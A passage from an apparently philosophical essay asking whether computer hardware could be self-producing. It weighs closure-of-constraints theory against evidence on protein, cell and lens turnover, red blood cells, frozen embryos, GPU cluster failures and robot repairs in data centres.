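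They argue that a closed set needs both kinds of dependence. This is easy to see when the constraints form a ring, each depending on just one other. If every constraint worked on a slower timescale than the one it helped to produce, the timescales would get slower at each step round the ring and still return to the first one, which is impossible. A ring could avoid having both kinds only if all the timescales were exactly equal.

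### What happens when a part lasts

On Montévil and Mossio's account, a part must stay the same for a while to be a constraint. A molecule that a reaction consumed would be an ingredient of the reaction rather than a constraint on it. So a lasting part doesn't by itself show that a system fails to produce itself. It also matters whether the system helps to produce the part over some longer period.

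Cells may even benefit from durable parts. *Protein turnover in plants* explains that replacing enzymes prone to damage takes energy that a plant could otherwise use to grow. In the small plant *Arabidopsis*, faster protein turnover went with slower growth. That is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if replacing fragile parts leaves cells with less energy for growth.

Montévil and Mossio remark that a computer's parts don't disintegrate when someone takes the machine apart, and they think this distinguishes computers from organisms, whose parts depend on the whole. The contrast is real but depends on the timescale. A purified enzyme can keep working in a test tube for some time after its cell has died, although nothing in the tube will make another.

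Their account has less clear implications for a part that a system makes once and keeps for its whole life. They write that closure should hold over any stretch of a system's life long enough to include the relevant dependencies. If the part never needs remaking, no later stretch includes its production, which suggests that it becomes like the barnacle's rock, something the system relies on but does not currently produce. But their definition of dependence requires only that the part would have lacked its useful features without the process that produced it, and this remains true of a part made long ago.

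Whether past production is enough for closure matters little for one long-lived biological molecule if the system keeps remaking enough of its other parts, because those parts can form a closed set with or without it. It does matter for a machine that builds itself once and then stops, which can have closure only if past production is enough. The requirement about timescales probably deserves more weight, because Montévil and Mossio are trying to explain how a system maintains itself.

 

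A computer chip easily meets both conditions for being a constraint, because it channels electric currents and they leave it intact. It is still an open question whether anything it channels helps to make chips.

Rubin and colleagues also hold that an organism's efficient causes must be able to become material ones, as when a cell breaks down an old enzyme and puts its amino acids into new proteins. They say that nothing of the kind happens in non-living natural systems. This condition would bring back something close to a requirement of material turnover, but it doesn't follow from closure to efficient causation. A cell that threw away its worn-out enzymes and built new ones entirely from fresh amino acids would be wasteful, but it would still make every enzyme it had.

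### Choosing the timescale and the limits of the set

Montévil and Mossio require a constraint to meet both conditions at the same timescale. Otherwise, a theorist might be able to turn almost anything into a constraint by choosing a short enough timescale, since almost anything stays the same for a microsecond. An ice cube in a drink hardly changes in a microsecond, but it hardly cools the drink in that time either. Over several minutes it does cool the drink, but it melts as it does so, so it isn't a constraint on the cooling at either timescale.

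The timescale still involves some choice, because it depends on which process one has in mind. A physiologist could study how oxygen moves along a short piece of vein or around the whole body, and the times would differ. This seems harmless, because once the physiologist has picked a process, whether the vein keeps its shape for long enough is a matter of fact.

Deciding which constraints belong to the set is harder. The heart and lungs depend on each other, but Montévil and Mossio don't want to count them as a closed system of their own. They therefore attribute closure only to the largest set of mutually dependent constraints in the available description. Biologists never have a complete description of an organism, so they may have to revise the set as they learn more, but this doesn't show that organisms lack definite limits.

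But under the rule about the largest set, if two organisms can't survive without each other, the set includes both and neither organism is closed by itself. Montévil and Mossio admit that this would be a serious weakness, since such partnerships are common. They respond with a measure that comes in degrees, K(V), which is the number of dependencies between constraints within a volume of space V. If V starts inside one cell and expands, K(V) rises quickly until V includes the whole cell, then levels off until V reaches the partner. The places where the rise stops mark the boundaries between the two.

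They call this measure preliminary, and it depends on how one counts. They allow biologists to group several proteins that help with folding into a single constraint, which would lower K(V). These choices probably affect the count itself more than the point where it levels off. Still, a tendency to closure that comes in degrees is quite different from Maturana and Varela's view that a system is either autopoietic or not.

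### Does closure admit too much?

The water cycle is circular, but Montévil and Mossio deny that it is closed in their sense. Rain, rivers, the sea and clouds are stages through which water passes, while the sun and the ground constrain the cycle from outside. Mossio and Alvaro Moreno make a similar point about balls on a frictionless billiard table, which could keep one another moving forever without making or maintaining any of the balls.

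A river and its bed come closer to self-production, since the bed guides the water from day to day and the water carves the bed over centuries. The river probably doesn't qualify either, because the bed is one constraint that helps to maintain itself, not a set of constraints that produce one another. It may still have some degree of self-maintenance. In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2017) say it is controversial whether self-organizing physical systems have some simpler kind of self-determination.

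Economies are harder to exclude. Montévil and Mossio consider a group in which some people hunt and others cook. The hunters and cooks depend on each other, but the dependence on hunting is presumably indirect, because cooking and other processes come between the hunt and its benefits. So the group isn't strictly closed. Montévil and Mossio concede that this case needs a more detailed description.

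The reply doesn't cover every economy. A workshop might use lathes to shape the shafts of drills, and drills to bore the holes in lathes. Making one shaft barely changes the lathe, though the lathe wears out over the years and needs replacing. If nobody alters the holes after drilling, their width depends directly on the drill. The lathes and drills then seem to meet the definition. Montévil and Mossio could answer that these tools belong to a larger set that includes the workers and the power supply. But the candidate for closure would then be the whole economy, including its people, so the definition would hardly be more restrictive.

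Mossio and Bich say that ecosystems and partnerships between species might have closure on their account, but that closure outside biology is highly unlikely. This is an estimate of what we will find, so an artificial system could still meet the definition. Montévil and Mossio also deny that everything with closure is an organism, so an ecosystem with closure would not refute them, though it would be a problem for anyone who treated closure as a full definition of life.

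The philosopher Justin Garson raises a related objection to using closure to explain biological functions. On a simple version of that explanation, a part's function is whatever it does that helps it persist. Garson imagines a gas leak in a laboratory that knocks out any scientist who tries to seal it. The leak thereby helps itself persist, but nobody would say that knocking out scientists is its biological function. The example counts against the simple version, but it doesn't satisfy Montévil and Mossio's definition, because the hole in the pipe and the unconscious scientist don't produce each other.

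Rider (2024), in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, gives a more general defence, arguing that critics who say the theory applies to too many things misunderstand it. According to Rider, the theory builds general models for research and so has to leave out a good deal of detail. That may well be the best way for biologists to use it, since a model can help their research even if it fits some things that aren't alive. But it makes closure less useful for showing that computers can't be conscious, because we have to be able to use a requirement for consciousness to identify the systems that fail to meet it.

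## What living bodies replace and what they keep

In the early twentieth century, many physiologists thought of the adult body much as Jonas later thought of an engine. Food was the fuel, and the tissues were a fixed machine that needed occasional small repairs. In the 1930s, the biochemist Rudolf Schoenheimer, who had left Germany for Columbia University, found a way to test this. He fed animals heavy isotopes, atoms that behave chemically much like ordinary ones but weigh more, so that he could tell which atoms in the body had come from the food.

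In 1935 Rudolf Schoenheimer and David Rittenberg fed mice fat containing heavy hydrogen. Much of it turned up in the animals' fat stores, which meant that the mice had been burning older fat in its place. In 1939 Schoenheimer and his colleagues gave adult rats the amino acid leucine, marked with heavy nitrogen, for three days. More than half of the heavy nitrogen ended up in the rats' body proteins, and some had moved into other amino acids. The rats weren't growing, so if their tissues had been fixed, nearly all of it should have left in their urine. In *The Dynamic State of Body Constituents* (1942), published after his death, Schoenheimer concluded that the body continually replaces its structural materials as well as its fuel.

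Heavy nitrogen in a rat's liver could mean either that living cells were replacing their proteins or that new cells were replacing dead ones. David Hogness, Melvin Cohn and Jacques Monod raised this doubt in 1955, after they found that growing *E. coli* bacteria hardly broke down their proteins at all. Later work showed that animal cells do replace their own proteins, so Schoenheimer was largely right about animals. In a fast-growing bacterium, however, most new proteins add to the old ones rather than replace them, and the cell's two daughters divide them all. This comes close to the imaginary machine that produces itself by growing and never replaces a part, although some bacterial proteins do break down, especially when food runs short.

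### How many cells a person replaces

Sender and Milo (2021), in *The distribution of cellular turnover in the human body*, estimated how many cells an adult replaces each day. They combined existing figures for the number, mass and lifespan of each major cell type rather than tracing atoms. Dividing the number of cells by their lifespan gives the daily turnover. For example, *The Red Blood Cell–Liver Axis* (2026) reports that an adult has about 25 trillion red blood cells, which live about 120 days, so the body has to make roughly 200 billion a day.

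Sender and Milo estimate that the body makes 330 ± 20 billion cells a day, with a total mass of 80 ± 20 grams. At that rate, it takes around three months to make 30 trillion cells, roughly the number in an adult. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Cell Replacement by the Numbers* (2021), we also make our own weight in new cells every year and a half. This presumably refers to the weight of the body's cells, without the fluid and bone mineral between them, since 80 grams a day adds up to only about 44 kilograms in that time.

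A few kinds of cell account for most of these totals. Close to 90 per cent of the cells replaced each day are blood cells. By mass, Sender and Milo attribute about 40 per cent of the turnover to blood and another 40 per cent to the lining of the gut. Fat and muscle make up about 72 per cent of the body's cell mass, according to Mark Fischetti in *Scientific American*, and their cells last on average 12 and 50 years respectively. So a man could make a whole body's worth of new cells every three months and still have most of the muscle cells he had ten years ago.

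Neurons last longer still. Researchers can estimate their age because nuclear weapons tests in the 1950s and early 1960s nearly doubled the amount of radioactive carbon-14 in the air. The level has fallen steadily since the test ban of 1963. Plants take up the carbon-14, people absorb it through food, and a cell builds some of it into its DNA when it copies the DNA before dividing. The carbon-14 in a neuron's DNA therefore shows roughly when the neuron formed.

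Ernst and Frisén (2015), in *Adult Neurogenesis in Humans*, write that most neurons form before birth and that the brain never replaces them. Carbon dating has found no new neurons in the adult neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. *Sexual Dimorphism in the Human Olfactory Bulb* cites an estimate that the human olfactory bulb, which processes smell, adds only 0.008 per cent of its neurons each year, or less than 1 per cent in a century.

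There may be exceptions. Carbon dating suggested that adults gain about 700 neurons a day in the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. But *Understanding the Real State of Human Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis* also describes a 2018 study of brain tissue that detected no new neurons there in adults, and the question was still open when the review appeared. A carbon-dating study of five people, *Evidence for postnatal neurogenesis in the human amygdala*, found signs that some neurons form after birth in the amygdala, which is involved in emotion. Even if these exceptions are real, most of an old person's neurons are about as old as the person.

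### Old neurons with new proteins

Jonas allowed DNA and neurons as exceptions to the replacement of the body's material. He seems to have been mostly right about DNA, but a neuron can last a lifetime while replacing nearly all of its proteins.

Fornasiero, Mandad and colleagues (2018), in *Precisely measured protein lifetimes in the mouse brain reveal differences across tissues*, fed mice the amino acid lysine, marked with heavy carbon, for 5, 14 or 21 days. They then measured how much of each protein in the brain contained it. Their main difficulty was that mice reuse lysine from proteins they have broken down. They estimated that only about half of the lysine in new brain proteins came straight from food. They checked their model of this recycling in several ways, for example by making mice produce a foreign protein at a chosen time and measuring how much marked lysine went into it.

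They obtained half-lives, which they call "lifetimes", for about 3,500 proteins. In the cortex, most were between 3 and 13 days, but a few were several hundred days. At a half-life of 13 days, fewer than one in 200 million of the original copies would be left after a year.

But a standard statistical curve that fitted most of the lifetimes underestimated the number of long-lasting proteins. It implied that fewer than 0.5 per cent would have half-lives above 26 days, and about 5 per cent did. Fornasiero and colleagues added feeding periods of 30 and 60 days to measure these proteins, and they classed the most durable 2 per cent of protein kinds as extremely long-lived. These proteins' share by weight may well be larger, since the team also found that more abundant proteins tend to last longer.

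Toyama, Savas and colleagues (2013), in *Identification of Long-Lived Proteins Reveals Exceptional Stability of Essential Cellular Structures*, had looked for such proteins in rats. They fed females a diet in which all the nitrogen was the heavy isotope, kept the pups on it until they were six weeks old, and then switched them to ordinary food. They examined rats from several litters at the switch and 4, 6, 9 and 12 months later. Any heavy nitrogen still in a rat's brain had entered its body before the switch.

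After six months, the proteins that still contained heavy nitrogen included histones (which DNA winds around), parts of myelin (the insulation around nerve fibres) and, more surprisingly, a few enzymes. In neurons, one type of histone still had up to 85 per cent heavy nitrogen after a year. Cells install this type only when they copy their DNA, which neurons no longer do.

Toyama and colleagues focused mostly on nuclear pores, the channels through which molecules enter and leave a cell's nucleus. Each pore consists of many copies of more than 30 proteins. Within a year the neurons had completely replaced one part of the pore's scaffold, but about a quarter of another part, the Nup205 complex, was still original. The number of pores per nucleus stayed about the same. Toyama and colleagues infer that the cell keeps each pore and replaces it piece by piece, because the two parts changed at different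 rates. The neuron does replace the Nup205 complex, but very slowly. At a steady rate, about 6 per cent of the original complexes would remain after two years.

A part can also last while the cell keeps making new copies of it. Two pore proteins, Nup96 and Nup98, start as a single chain that cuts itself in two, so the cell makes equal numbers of each. After six months, the rats had replaced all their Nup98 but still had some of their original Nup96. The number of pores wasn't growing, so the cells were presumably breaking down most of the new Nup96 without using it.

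*Systematic analysis of protein turnover in primary cells* (2018) reports that non-dividing cells grown outside the body replace pore proteins much faster. However, Fornasiero and colleagues found that most proteins are shorter-lived in cultured neurons than in the brain, and their list of the brain's most durable proteins includes pore proteins, so the 2018 result does not refute the evidence for long-lived pore proteins. Other tissues also have long-lived proteins. In *Long-lived mitochondrial cristae proteins in mouse heart and brain*, Bomba-Warczak and colleagues (2021) found that some proteins persist for months in mitochondria, the structures that supply most of a cell's energy.

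RNA can last as well, though cells break down much of it within hours. Zocher, McCloskey and colleagues (2024), in *Life-long persistence of nuclear RNAs in the mouse brain*, injected mice three to five days after birth with a marked form of uridine, one of RNA's building blocks. In some brain cells, marked RNA was still in the nucleus two years later, which is most of a mouse's life. Zocher and colleagues also found that the cells needed this RNA to keep part of their DNA tightly packed, so it was still working after outlasting almost all the proteins around it.

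### Lenses and teeth

The core of the eye's lens is a more extreme case. Its cells form mostly before birth and then break down their own nuclei and most of their other internal structures, which would otherwise scatter light. The cells remain densely packed with transparent proteins called crystallins. No blood vessels reach them, and the lens can't shed them because a capsule encloses it.

Lynnerup, Kjeldsen and colleagues (2008), in *Radiocarbon Dating of the Human Eye Lens Crystallines*, measured carbon-14 in the lens cores of 13 deceased people. The levels matched those in the air around the time of each person's birth, closely enough to usually give the year of birth to within about a year and a half. In the model that best fitted their data, the lens proteins called crystallins formed fastest between six months before birth and the first birthday, and after the age of 25 they formed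 at only 0.6 per cent of that rate. The team concluded that the body never replaces a crystallin once it has formed. The only other human tissue they knew of that lasts for life in this way was tooth enamel.

Their conclusion now needs some qualification. In *Carbon turnover in the water-soluble protein of the adult human lens*, Stewart, Lango and colleagues (2013) separated the protein from 16 lens cores, taken from people aged 42 to 83, into water-soluble and insoluble parts. The carbon in the insoluble part was about as old as the cells, but the carbon in the soluble part was younger in every lens. In one 80-year-old's lens, the soluble protein had about 7 per cent more carbon-14 than the insoluble protein. That person was already in their late twenties when the bomb tests raised carbon-14 levels, so some of the carbon must have arrived in adulthood.

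Stewart and colleagues suggest that proteins move into the core of the lens from younger cells further out, and that the lens may also repair some of its proteins. Neither process would require the oldest cells to resume making proteins. The lens's fats do not seem to be replaced. *No turnover in lens lipids for the entire human lifespan* reports that lens fats from 23 donors had the carbon-14 levels of the donors' birth years. So an old person's lens still contains a good deal of material from around the time of birth, though some molecules in its core are newer.

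### Atoms, molecules, cells and organs

Whether a body replaces its parts depends on what counts as a part. The gut replaces its lining every few days and remains the same gut. A neuron in the cortex lasts for life, but most of its protein molecules are replaced within weeks. The nuclear pore, a structure larger than a molecule but smaller than a cell, also outlasts the molecules in it.

A cell can replace a protein molecule but keep its atoms, by breaking it down and using the amino acids to make another copy. The brain does this a great deal, as Fornasiero and colleagues' estimate for lysine shows. Conversely, an intact protein continually swaps some of its hydrogen atoms with hydrogen from the surrounding water.

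| | Atoms | Molecules | Cells | Organ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lining of the gut | Replaced | Replaced | Replaced within days | Stays |
| Most proteins in a cortical neuron | Replaced, with much recycling | Replaced within weeks | Stay | Stays |
| DNA in a cortical neuron | Mostly stay | Stays, apart from repairs | Stay | Stays |
| Core of the lens | Mostly stay | Mostly stay | Stay | Stays |

Premise 2, which requires a system to rebuild its physical parts, is most plausible if those parts are molecules, especially the enzymes and other proteins that carry out most of a cell's functions. The parts can't be atoms, because no organism makes those. Cells are a poor choice too, because the brain replaces very few of its neurons, and a rule that it must replace its cells would count against the organ most closely tied to human consciousness. Even for molecules, the premise can't require a system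 to keep rebuilding *all* its parts, because people wouldn't meet that requirement.

The measurements also do not show how much the lasting molecules contribute to what stays the same about a person. *Do Perineuronal Nets Stabilize the Engram of a Synaptic Circuit?* proposes that a memory could last for decades because a stable material around neurons holds it. The paper also describes a rival account, in which short-lived proteins at the connections between neurons pass the information on to the copies that replace them. On that account, a memory could outlast every molecule that had stored it, provided the copying was accurate enough.

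### Red blood cells

A mature human red blood cell has no nucleus or ribosomes, so it can't make proteins. It also has few or no mitochondria, and it gets its energy by breaking down glucose without oxygen. For about four months, it uses this energy to pump ions across its membrane and keep its haemoglobin able to carry oxygen, using the enzymes it had when it matured.

The cell still constantly rebuilds ATP and makes glutathione, a small molecule that protects it from damage. But it can't make new copies of the enzymes that do this work, or of the proteins in its membrane. In Rosen's terms, it has a metabolism, M, without the repair system, R, that would renew it. Its enzymes are constraints on its reactions in Montévil and Mossio's sense, but they don't form a closed set, because another cell in the bone marrow made them before this one matured. So on a strict reading of any of these theories,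 a mature red blood cell doesn't produce itself.

If everything alive must produce itself, a red blood cell isn't alive. This is an awkward result, because red blood cells make up about 25 trillion of the body's 30 trillion cells, and most biologists would readily call them living. They take in food, use energy and regulate what is inside them. Someone could still accept the result and say that red blood cells are more like tiny bags of useful chemicals.

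Like a computer, a red blood cell uses energy to run parts that something else made and that it can't replace. A computer can sit without power for years and then start again, but a red blood cell without ATP can no longer control its ions, and it eventually loses its shape and breaks up. Unlike a computer, then, the cell needs a constant supply of energy just to stay in one piece. This dependence isn't self-production, because the cell never rebuilds its enzymes.

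### Dormant and frozen organisms

Some organisms can stop nearly all their chemistry and start it again. Tardigrades, animals less than about a millimetre long, curl up and dry out when their surroundings become dry. The biologist David Keilin called this condition cryptobiosis, or hidden life, in 1959. Freezing can have a similar effect. In 2016 Megumu Tsujimoto and colleagues reported that they had revived tardigrades from Antarctic moss after more than 30 years in a freezer, and that some later reproduced.

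It matters whether the chemistry has nearly stopped or completely stopped. If everything in an animal slowed to a ten-thousandth of its normal speed, a protein with a normal half-life of ten days would have one of about 270 years. Someone who thinks self-production has no minimum speed could say the animal was still producing itself, only very slowly. That argument doesn't apply to an embryo in liquid nitrogen, at −196 °C, because its metabolism has, for practical purposes, stopped.

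No process maintains the embryo's organization while it is frozen. It survives because its parts stay where they are, as a stone arch does. Jonas could agree with a strict reading of Maturana and Varela that the frozen embryo isn't living, but he would then have to say either that it stops living and later starts again, or that it is in some third condition between life and death. Keilin favoured something like the latter.

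### What defenders can say about lasting parts

One can respond that neither the lens nor the red blood cell is a whole organism. A person produces herself, but not all of her parts have to produce themselves or be replaced. This seems right, and it applies to tooth enamel too. Anyone who accepts this, however, can't object to a machine merely because it contains a chip that lasts ten years and can't repair itself. They have to ask whether the chip belongs to a larger system that produces itself.

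They also need a rule for what belongs to the larger system. Requiring the part and the system to sustain each other would work better than just including whatever made the part, which would make any computer self-producing if we counted its factory as part of it. Red blood cells and bone marrow meet this requirement because the marrow makes the cells, and the cells bring the marrow the oxygen it needs to make more. A chip would also qualify if it helped to sustain the process that makes chips, however long the chip lasted.

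Appealing to the whole organism doesn't help with the frozen embryo, because the whole embryo has stopped. A defender can reply that the embryo can resume building its own parts. The ability to resume isn't enough by itself, since a computer can also resume when someone plugs it in. But a thawed embryo uses warmth from the clinic and food from the mother to build its own enzymes, while a computer with a dead processor needs someone to fit a new one. So a defender can treat the embryo as self-producing without treating today's computers the same way, though a switched-off machine that could rebuild itself would then qualify too.

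This second response fails for red blood cells and lens cores, which can no longer make proteins. A defender could say that lasting parts still count because the organism made them. A person's tooth enamel, for example, was made by that person's own body, even though the process ended in their teens. If that is enough, the age of a machine's chips would be no objection, provided the machine had made them itself.

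Some parts of a self-producing system can come from outside it, just as some can last for life. After a large transfusion, many of a patient's red blood cells come from other people's bone marrow, and they can go on working for weeks. The patient is still producing herself during that time. Everyone also starts life as an egg cell that their mother's body made. Toyama and colleagues mention cohesin, a protein that holds paired chromosomes together in the egg and may have been there since the mother's birth, decades earlier.

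The defender is left with a claim about how much of itself a system makes, and which parts. A patient with donated blood still makes nearly all her other proteins, including the ones that make proteins, whereas a red blood cell makes none. It is hard to say where to draw the line between them. But any version of premise 2 strict enough to exclude the patient is too strict, and the same allowance for old or borrowed parts must apply to machines.

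## Why present computer hardware does not produce itself

A person can keep the same tooth enamel for life and rely for weeks on donated blood, so having chips that are old or made elsewhere isn't enough to show that a computer doesn't produce itself. Silicon hardware also changes as it runs. After five years of use, a processor still has nearly all its original atoms, but its electrical state has been changing billions of times a second and some of its parts have been slowly wearing out.

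### What changes in a running machine

A processor contains billions of transistors, tiny electrical switches made mostly of silicon. While it runs, charge moves on and off the transistors and along the wires between them. Nearly all the electrical energy ends up as heat, which fans or pumped liquid carry away. Electrons enter and leave the chip, but they don't turn into new transistors.

Main memory changes even when the processor is idle. It usually stores each bit as charge on a capacitor, and the charge leaks. Before too much of it is lost, a circuit has to read the bit and write it back, typically at least once every 64 milliseconds, or more than a million times a day.

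Like protein turnover, memory refresh keeps restoring something that decays, so a pattern outlasts the charge or molecules that carried it. But refreshing memory only puts charge back into the same capacitor, while a cell that has lost an enzyme builds another one.

Error correction also restores states. Suppose a memory chip arranges its bits in a grid and records whether each row and column has an odd or even number of 1s. If a stray particle flips one bit, one row and one column will no longer match their records. The wrong bit is where they cross, so the machine can flip it back. Servers use codes that need fewer extra bits, but the principle is similar. Correcting a bit doesn't repair a broken memory cell. Some memory chips can switch to a spare row of cells, but the factory made that row along with the rest of the chip.

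Parts also degrade with use. The current in a very thin wire gradually pushes metal atoms along it, and the wire can eventually break. Transistors switch more slowly as charge gets trapped in their insulating layers. Flash memory, which stores data in solid-state drives, wears out faster. Each time the drive erases and rewrites a memory cell, it forces electrons through an insulating layer and slightly damages it. Many cells become unreliable after a few thousand rewrites. The drive can spread the rewriting evenly and stop using worn cells, but it can't replace the damaged insulation.

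A running computer therefore constantly renews its states but does not renew its parts. Ashby's rule f, which takes a machine from one state to the next, describes memory refresh and error correction well. Rosen asked what produces f, and in a computer's case a factory produces it.

### One transistor over half a nanosecond and over five years

The voltage at one terminal of a transistor, the gate, determines whether current can flow between two others. The transistor is a constraint on that current in Montévil and Mossio's sense, because the silicon's shape and impurities affect where the charge goes but do not change while it moves.

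In a processor whose clock ticks two billion times a second, a transistor that works for five years lasts for about 300 million billion ticks. An enzyme that carries out 100 reactions a second and has a half-life of 20 hours has an even chance of lasting for 7.2 million reactions. Relative to the time each takes to do its job once, the transistor lasts roughly 40 billion times as long as the enzyme. The difference is one of degree, because both parts are stable while they work and degrade over some longer period.

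An enzyme and a transistor differ more in what happens after they fail. A ribosome makes the next copy of the enzyme, and the enzyme may in turn help supply the ribosome's building blocks. The next transistor comes from a fabrication plant, where machines build up patterned layers on a silicon wafer in hundreds of steps over weeks or months. The current through the old transistor usually contributes nothing to this work. A processor could run a chatbot for five years and contribute nothing to making its successor, except perhaps revenue to pay for it.

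If transistors were as fragile as enzymes and every data centre received new chips each morning, computers would replace their parts about as fast as a cell does. They would be no closer to producing themselves, because something else would still make the parts.

### How often the hardware fails

Even long-lasting parts fail often when there are enough of them. Most AI computing runs on chips called graphics processing units, or GPUs, and companies now connect tens of thousands of them to train a single model. *MCCL* (2026), a paper about how GPUs exchange data, cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would probably have its first failure within half an hour, even if the link from each network card to its switch lasted five years on average. Five years is about 43,800 hours, so one of the 100,000 links would fail about every 26 minutes.

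Real links may last much longer than that. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that 0.057 per cent of such links fail each month at the Chinese company Alibaba, which would mean one failure about every 13 hours among 100,000 links. But many other things can also go wrong.

Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in Meta's paper *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe a training job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. They attribute 78 per cent of the interruptions to hardware. GPU memory was the largest single cause, accounting for 155 of the 678 interruptions they list.

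The reported rate for 100,000 GPUs is one failure every 18 minutes. If each server holds eight GPUs, scaling up the smaller job's failure rate in proportion to the number of GPUs would give one failure about every 50 minutes, so the number of GPUs presumably doesn't fully explain the higher rate.

Some faults are hard to notice because the chip produces a wrong result without any error signal, which is called silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that when Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs, it attributed six interruptions in 54 days to such corruption. In a later job on 32,000 GPUs, corruption and other numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven servers. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Some of the investigations took days.

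These figures don't measure how fast operators replace parts in the clusters. One faulty server can cause several interruptions, and rebooting cleared many of the operating system faults. A bug in the drives' own software caused many of the solid-state drive failures. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) also warns that not every machine taken out of service is broken, since operators remove some for running slowly and others as a precaution. *ReviveMoE* (2026) gives a figure that comes closer to a replacement rate. It reports that hardware in IBM's AI clusters failed at a rate of 2 to 5 per cent a month, and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor.

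The clusters are good at carrying on without a failed part. In the usual method of training, when one GPU fails, all the others stop and the job restarts from the last saved copy of the model. Meta keeps some GPUs on standby to replace failed ones quickly. Salpekar and colleagues divide the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs, and each group trains its own copy of the model on different data. When a GPU fails, only its group stops. After restarting, the group fetches the current state of the model from GPUs that kept working. With 100,000 GPUs, this raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44 to 80 per cent.

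If self-production required only that a system maintain its organization, the training job would be quite a good example. It survives the loss of almost any one part and rebuilds the lost part of its state from what remains. But it does not make its replacement GPUs, which arrive at the building already finished.

### Robots in the data centre

People still do most of the physical repairs, though Meta has begun to test robots for some of them. *Meta prova i robot nei data center* (Bai, 2026) summarizes a *Wired* report that relied on anonymous current and former employees. Meta is testing a robot arm that switches servers off and on, and another robot that replaces network cables. In some buildings, it already uses a much simpler device, a mechanical finger that people can operate remotely to press a computer's power button.

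Robotic maintenance of data centres is at an early stage. According to TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*, two robots with two arms each have been handling cables in Iowa under human supervision, and Meta is testing a machine in Ohio to reseat components by pulling them out and pushing them back in. Workers complain that the robots spend too long charging. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* adds that they are slower than human technicians. Still, one employee thought that a successful cable-swapping robot could take over up to 80 per cent of some people's work. Bai also reports that several start-ups are developing robots to assemble servers and replace components.

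If all of this succeeds, and robots diagnose and replace every broken part in a data centre, they would do the work of the carpenters who repaired the Ship of Theseus. But the replacement parts and the robots would still come from outside the data centre. Meta, for example, buys its robots from companies such as Kinova and ABB. The robots would also replace only a small share of the human labour that the data centre depends on. Information Age's *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs* cites an analysis that puts the usual workforce of an AI data centre at between 15 and 300, and many more people work in the industries that make what the data centre uses.

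### From the chip to its suppliers

Whether the parts come from outside depends on where we draw the line around the system. The table compares four places to draw it.

| System | What turns over | Who makes the replacements | Does the loop close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Charge and heat; the transistors and wires stay until the chip fails | A fabrication plant, which makes a whole new chip | No |
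| Server | Stored data and, occasionally, a memory module, drive or GPU | Outside manufacturers; technicians fit the parts | No |
| Data centre | Servers, drives and cables | Outside manufacturers; staff fit the parts, with robots on trial | No; it can work around a fault, but it needs a supply of finished parts |
| Data centre with its staff and suppliers | Nearly everything, including the suppliers' own machines | People and machines inside the system, if it includes the suppliers' suppliers | Perhaps, but the system is then a large part of an industrial economy |

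In the largest system, some chips help to make other chips. Engineers design new processors on computers, and other computers control the machines in the fabrication plant. The chips in those machines wear out and need replacing, so the plant depends on the kind of product it makes, rather like the workshop whose lathes and drills helped to make one another.

But this larger loop, the economy as a whole, includes many people, whose bodies already produce themselves. They run the plants and mines, repair the roads and decide what to buy. Even if the economy counts as self-producing, that doesn't mean every chip in it is, just as a red blood cell doesn't produce itself by belonging to a person who does. Many chips are also less clearly part of the loop than the blood cell is part of the body, since a processor that only generates holiday pictures contributes, at most, some revenue to making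 its successors.

### Schwitzgebel's desktop computer

In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, Schwitzgebel says one could even argue that his desktop computer is already minimally autopoietic. It draws power from its surroundings and uses it to stay in an orderly state. It checks itself for errors, updates its software and repels viruses. It doesn't order or install new hardware, but its effects on Schwitzgebel sometimes lead him to have a part replaced.

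Most of these activities maintain the computer's state but do not make its parts. The indirect influence on its owner is a harder case, because organisms also get others to do things for them. A baby cries and someone brings milk. But the baby's body then turns the milk into its own tissue, while the computer receives a finished processor that someone only has to plug in. If causing a person to fetch a finished part were enough for self-production, a worn tyre that causes the driver to go to the garage would help to make the car self-producing.

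Schwitzgebel also raises the possibility of treating the computer's electrical configuration as the self-producing system and the hardware as its environment. This is harder to dismiss. Some fast memory in processors needs no periodic refreshing, because each memory cell has two circuits that keep each other's output steady. Each circuit gives a high voltage when it receives a low one, and vice versa, and the output of each is the input of the other. If the first circuit's output is high, the second's is low, which keeps the first one high. Charge leaks away all the time, but each voltage keeps open the path through which the power supply tops up the other.

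The two voltages maintain each other. They are also precarious in Di Paolo's sense, because if someone cut the connections between the circuits and left the power on, nothing would hold either voltage where it was. On a generous reading, they form a small closed set of constraints, since each channels the current that sustains the other.

However, Schwitzgebel's suggestion works only if we leave the transistors out of the set, although they do most of the channelling. An organism also depends on things outside it, as the barnacle depends on its rock, but it makes its own enzymes, whereas the voltages don't make any of the circuits through which they act on each other. They don't make a boundary either, since the chip's designers decided where each memory cell would end. The suggestion therefore identifies something in a computer that maintains itself, but it does so by treating the hardware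 as outside the system, so that it no longer matters that the hardware doesn't produce itself.

### Static hardware and pre-fabricated parts

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, take the opposite view of computers. They argue that it would be rational to unplug a machine that begged for its life if its power were needed to keep a premature baby alive, because the machine would only seem conscious. In their wider theory, consciousness is fundamental, and a living, self-producing body is what a conscious subject looks like from outside. Readers can assess their claims about hardware without accepting that theory.

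They reason that a subject needs a boundary between itself and everything else. Since physical things tend towards disorder, a boundary that nothing maintains will eventually dissolve, and they think only self-production can maintain one for long. An AI runs on a "static substrate", so it has no boundary of its own. We could locate it in a GPU, in the data centre or across a whole network that includes the power station, and they think any choice would be arbitrary.

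The word "static" is misleading here. If all unmaintained boundaries dissolve, then silicon isn't static either, as Meta's engineers have found. It would be more accurate to say that nothing running on the hardware rebuilds it. Bekkers and Ciaunica come closer to this when they object to systems that maintain themselves with "pre-fabricated parts" and a control loop that someone else designed. The objection to pre-fabricated parts is the right one to make against present computers, provided it allows for borrowed parts such as donated blood. The objection to the control loop is about where a system came from, which is a poor guide to whether it produces itself now.

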